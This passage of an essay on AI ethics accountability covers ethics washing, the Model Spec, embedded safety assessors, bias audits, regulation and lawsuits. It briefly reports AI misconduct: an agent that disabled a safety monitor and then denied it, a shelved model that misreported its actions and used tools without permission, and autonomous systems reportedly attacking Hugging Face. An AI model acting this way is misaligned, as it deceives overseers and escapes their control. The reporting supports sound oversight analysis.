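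The last difference is accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a developer expelled by the ACM can usually keep working. Eliot looks to lawsuits and regulation to hold developers accountable. Mittelstadt would also consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Eliot's article does not propose this. Mittelstadt concedes, however, that medicine's standards have not prevented every abuse. Since 2019, the EU has also adopted its AI Act, which adds legal accountability there but does not make AI development a licensed profession.

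Herzog and Blank object to reducing ethics to actionable rules, and the same objection could be raised against Eliot's call for "tangible and measurable" adoption. A developer told only to keep the impact ratio above 0.8 could comply by adding seven women to the shortlist at random, without asking whether the job requirements are necessary or why fewer of the women who applied met them.

However, several people interviewed by Morley and colleagues wanted enforceable standards, because principles meant different things to different people. Morley and colleagues would use ethics frameworks as guardrails and settle individual cases through open discussion. Eliot's "silver bullet" warning is compatible with this, but he does not explain what careful use of a tool involves. One sensible approach is to use a rule to start an inquiry. A ratio below 0.8 would then require the employer to investigate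 and explain the result, but a higher ratio would not excuse the employer from checking the other measures.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and the company trains and tests them against it. It is one of the most detailed attempts to turn principles into behaviour. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

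OpenAI does not expect a model to work out its behaviour from those words alone. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which the company wrote in March about the previous version, explains that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". OpenAI therefore specified that when honesty conflicts with warmth, a model should be polite but avoid white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests. It also gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers to difficult requests.

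A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets limits that nobody else can override, developers customise the model within those limits, and users direct it within the developers' settings. Most of the rules are still defaults that developers and users can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The October update also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

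The update still leaves much to the model's judgment. OpenAI wants its models to look beyond the literal wording of a request, but not to override a person's decision based on what the model thinks they "really" want. In one example, a user is about to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model can mention this "when appropriate" but should leave the decision to the user. There is no rule for how likely the regret must be, or for how often the model can raise such concerns before becoming a nuisance.

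In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the document solid overall but points out that its five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. The hiring system would be a hard case. If an employer asked the model to shortlist the 400 applicants "fairly", none of the five values would identify the right measure of fairness. The model could follow the guidance on ambiguous requests by explaining the options and asking the employer to choose, rather than silently making a decision that belongs to the employer.

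In March, OpenAI argued that more intelligent models would still need explicit guidance, because intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values. That is a good reason to publish more of the hard cases. It also means that a more capable model can only partly make up for vague principles.

A clear rule does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. In March it explained that training can lag behind the text, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches a model to give the right answer for the wrong reason. It also released test scenarios to measure how closely its models comply. Constantin reports an incident, disclosed by OpenAI a week before the October update, in which an agent disabled a safety monitor and later denied it. The previous version already prohibited lying, so clearer wording would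 probably not have prevented the denial.

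## Checking whether an organisation keeps to its principles

Ethics washing means claiming to follow ethics principles while doing little or nothing to follow them. Eliot's column of 9 June 2022 is about AI companies that do this. According to its Thinkers360 summary, the practice is widespread and the people responsible "need to be called out", but the summary gives no evidence of how common it is. A Carnegie Council page on the subject quotes a passage, under a shortened form of the column's title, that describes ethics washing as "giving lip service or window dressing" to ethical concerns.

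Eliot also warned in Forbes that firms can be "potentially legally held liable for their false claims", as quoted by the blogger Steven Mintz in Ethics Sage's *Is Your Organization Practicing Ethics Washing?* (2024). Mintz suggests that firms exaggerate partly because there is no agreed way to measure compliance, so they expect to be able to defend themselves if anyone asks.

### False claims and failed attempts

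Suppose the employer in the hiring example announces on its website that it tests its system for bias. The claim is false if it has never run a test. If it ran the tests, found that women did worse, changed the system and still shortlisted too few women, the claim is true but the principle has failed in practice. In a common intermediate case, an employer tests the system at launch, stops when the budget shrinks and leaves the announcement online.

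A rejected applicant would need the employer's records to tell these cases apart. Useful evidence would include dated test results, the name of the manager who received them, and what the employer changed afterwards. The best evidence is an occasion when following the principle hurt the business, such as by delaying a launch or losing a customer.

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, judge ethics washing by behaviour, because outsiders can observe what an organisation does but not what it intends. On their account, an organisation is ethics washing if it advertises a commitment to ethics and its actions fall too far short. They suggest that the size of the shortfall and the harm it could cause should both count. Even a sincere organisation could therefore be ethics washing if it did very little to meet its commitment.

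The right response still depends on the company's intentions. A company that tried and failed may need better methods, while one that lied is more likely to need a penalty. However, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone.

### Whether an ethics office has power

Companies often support their claims by pointing to an ethics office or council. Biddle and colleagues propose a test for whether such an office is more than symbolic, which is whether it has power in the organisation. They take their account of power from a theory published in 1971 by the organisation researcher David Hickson and colleagues. A unit has power if other units depend on it so much that closing it would seriously disrupt the organisation. It must meet three conditions, each at least to some degree:

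- It copes with uncertainty that affects the organisation. An ethics office might do this by influencing whether to release a system whose effects on the public are hard to predict.
- The organisation cannot easily replace it. Its staff might combine knowledge of ethics and AI with an ability to work with engineers, which few other people in the company have.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that their main work would soon suffer if it stopped.

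Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was a poor check on whether the company kept to its AI principles. Google announced it on 26 March 2019 to help apply those principles to difficult subjects such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of criticism of its membership.

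Google's council was not central, because no Google product needed its approval. It also did not appear to cope with uncertainty, since developers would have made the difficult decisions with or without it. Its members may have had expertise that was hard to replace, but a unit needs all three qualities to have power. Because the council lasted only nine days, this verdict is based on its design rather than its record. Google might have followed its advice voluntarily.

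One objection is that the test is too demanding, because even an office that only puts up posters might prompt a researcher to think about fairness. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen. They argue only that powerless offices are a common way of ethics washing, not that every organisation with one is doing it.

A more serious problem is that an office can have power and still fail. It may be too small for the company, enforce its principles only when there is no deadline to meet, or help managers conceal misconduct. It could even become indispensable by keeping regulators away, without improving any product. Biddle and colleagues therefore also ask what specific requirements the office sets for developers, how it justifies them, what its budget is and who monitors it. Their most revealing question is probably whether the office can refuse to approve a project and has ever done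 so.

They argue that an organisation that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions in good faith. A refusal to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof of it.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's safety staff helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company cancelled the planned October launch after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

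The model was also better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. This is good evidence that safety testing has some influence on the company's decisions. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act if safety and sales conflicted, because customers don't want an agent that misleads them and exceeds its instructions. Honesty is also one of the values in OpenAI's Model Spec, but the company would have had a commercial reason to fix this problem even without that principle.

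*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports OpenAI's decision to cancel a model. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Outsiders cannot tell from one cancellation whether OpenAI has released other models with similar faults. The company launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Comparing the two models' results on the same tests would help to show whether OpenAI fixed the faults or accepted them.

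### What outside assessors can see

Outside assessors could make that kind of comparison if the company let them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access". Altman did so after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

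Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun to receive such access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

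OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes further details of Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

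| Assessor | Access | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Approves which employees they may talk to freely; can request redactions; must formally confirm what employees tell them, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
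| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected internal tests and records of earlier runs | Approves Transluce's staff; decides on requests for more access; can request redactions; allows no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read employees' messages to each other on the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but considers it much less than Altman promised.

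In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check it.

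The assessors secured the right to describe these limits. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and say whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These arrangements give outsiders some of the answers Biddle and colleagues would want, because they make refusals public.

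The terms in the table don't let assessors block a release. Google's council couldn't either, but the assessors work on site, examine unreleased models and publish their findings.

Timing and money also affect assessors' independence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long one could keep the public from learning about a danger while it still matters.

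Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An assessor that depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it, which makes its findings harder to trust. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), the philosopher Harcourt compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

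### Bias audits in New York

Most organisations that use AI will never have a team of researchers on site and are more likely to be audited. Eliot discussed AI auditing in his column of 12 May 2022. According to the Thinkers360 summary, it was "still a nascent capability" and often overlooked compliance with AI ethics, but would become increasingly vital.

New York City had already passed Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools. A bias audit checks whether a system's results differ between groups of people. Since July 2023, employers covered by the law have had to get an independent audit no more than a year before using a tool, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity.

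The law does not set a ratio that a tool must reach. The employer in the hiring example could publish its ratio of 0.67 for women and keep using the system without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit also would not have to report how the system treated qualified applicants, or whether it disadvantaged older or disabled people.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. The students found audits from only 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

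The other employers had not necessarily broken the law by publishing no audit. Some may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, because it applies only when a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters give more weight to interviews than to the software's score could conclude that it has nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

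The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The potential cases were not proven breaches, but the difference suggests that the department had missed a lot. Relying on complaints worked poorly because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. The law would be easier to enforce if every large employer had to declare whether it uses such a tool and explain any exemption it claims, because failing to do so would itself be a breach.

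### Regulation and lawsuits

Of Eliot's five remedies, only regulation and lawsuits could impose a penalty from outside the organisation. In his SCL article, he asked for "sensible regulations" and warned that overreach could hold back beneficial AI and innovation. A year later, in *Adapting our laws to rein in AI* (2021), he described a movement to revise existing laws so that AI respects human rights.

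Regulation can also strengthen an organisation's own ethics staff. Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office can gain power when governments, customers or influential insiders put pressure on the company. If a mistake could lead to a large fine, managers have a reason to listen to the staff who might prevent it.

The EU AI Act, the hard law that grew partly out of earlier ethics guidelines, creates this kind of pressure. It has been in force since August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, including most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

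Hiring systems are "high-risk" under the Act. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Employers must tell candidates that they are using such a system. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for a first violation of New York's law is at most $500.

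The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties would apply to systems such as hiring tools by December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the current timetable before planning around either date.

Eliot's worry about overreach is reasonable, since a start-up can't easily comply with rules whose technical details are missing. But while regulation is delayed, people whom a faulty system rejects have fewer protections. Eliot does not explain how to tell a sensible regulation from an excessive one. New York's experience suggests that a law can also be so narrow and so weakly enforced that it changes little.

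Lawsuits can go ahead without new legislation. Eliot expected successful lawsuits to act as a "bellwether" and make developers take ethics more seriously. He also worried that baseless nuisance lawsuits would drain start-ups of money.

*Mobley v. Workday* is an important test of his expectation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that its screening tools had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the tools. Workday denies this and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

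In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, though she rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

The case has already shown software makers that they may be held liable for discrimination along with their customers. A lawsuit can also compel a company to hand over internal records, which journalists and applicants cannot do. New York's audits would not have revealed the alleged age discrimination, because they do not cover age.

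However, the case took more than two years to reach the May 2025 ruling, and few applicants could pay for such a case on their own. The judge rejected one of Mobley's theories, which shows that courts can remove weak arguments early and partly answers Eliot's concern about nuisance suits. Workday is large enough to defend itself for years, but a start-up might run out of money before a court dismissed a baseless claim.

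### Orders to destroy AI

In his column of 9 May 2022, Eliot considered a harsher penalty, "AI disgorgement", in which an authority orders a company to destroy an AI system. According to the Thinkers360 summary, the practice is increasingly common, but it is open to question whether it is proper and "realistically feasible".

The FTC used this remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had led users to believe it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. It used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology.

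The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, along with any facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It paid no fine. If it had deleted only the photos, it could have kept the technology it had built with them. The case also supports Eliot's warning about false claims, because the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about how it treated their data.

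Destruction was a proportionate remedy here because the improperly used photos had helped to create the models. Destroying a medical system would be harder to justify if patients now depended on it and only a few of the millions of records it had learned from were obtained improperly. In that case a regulator might order the company to retrain the system without those records and set a deadline for replacing it. Whether a model can be destroyed depends largely on who has copies, since a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.
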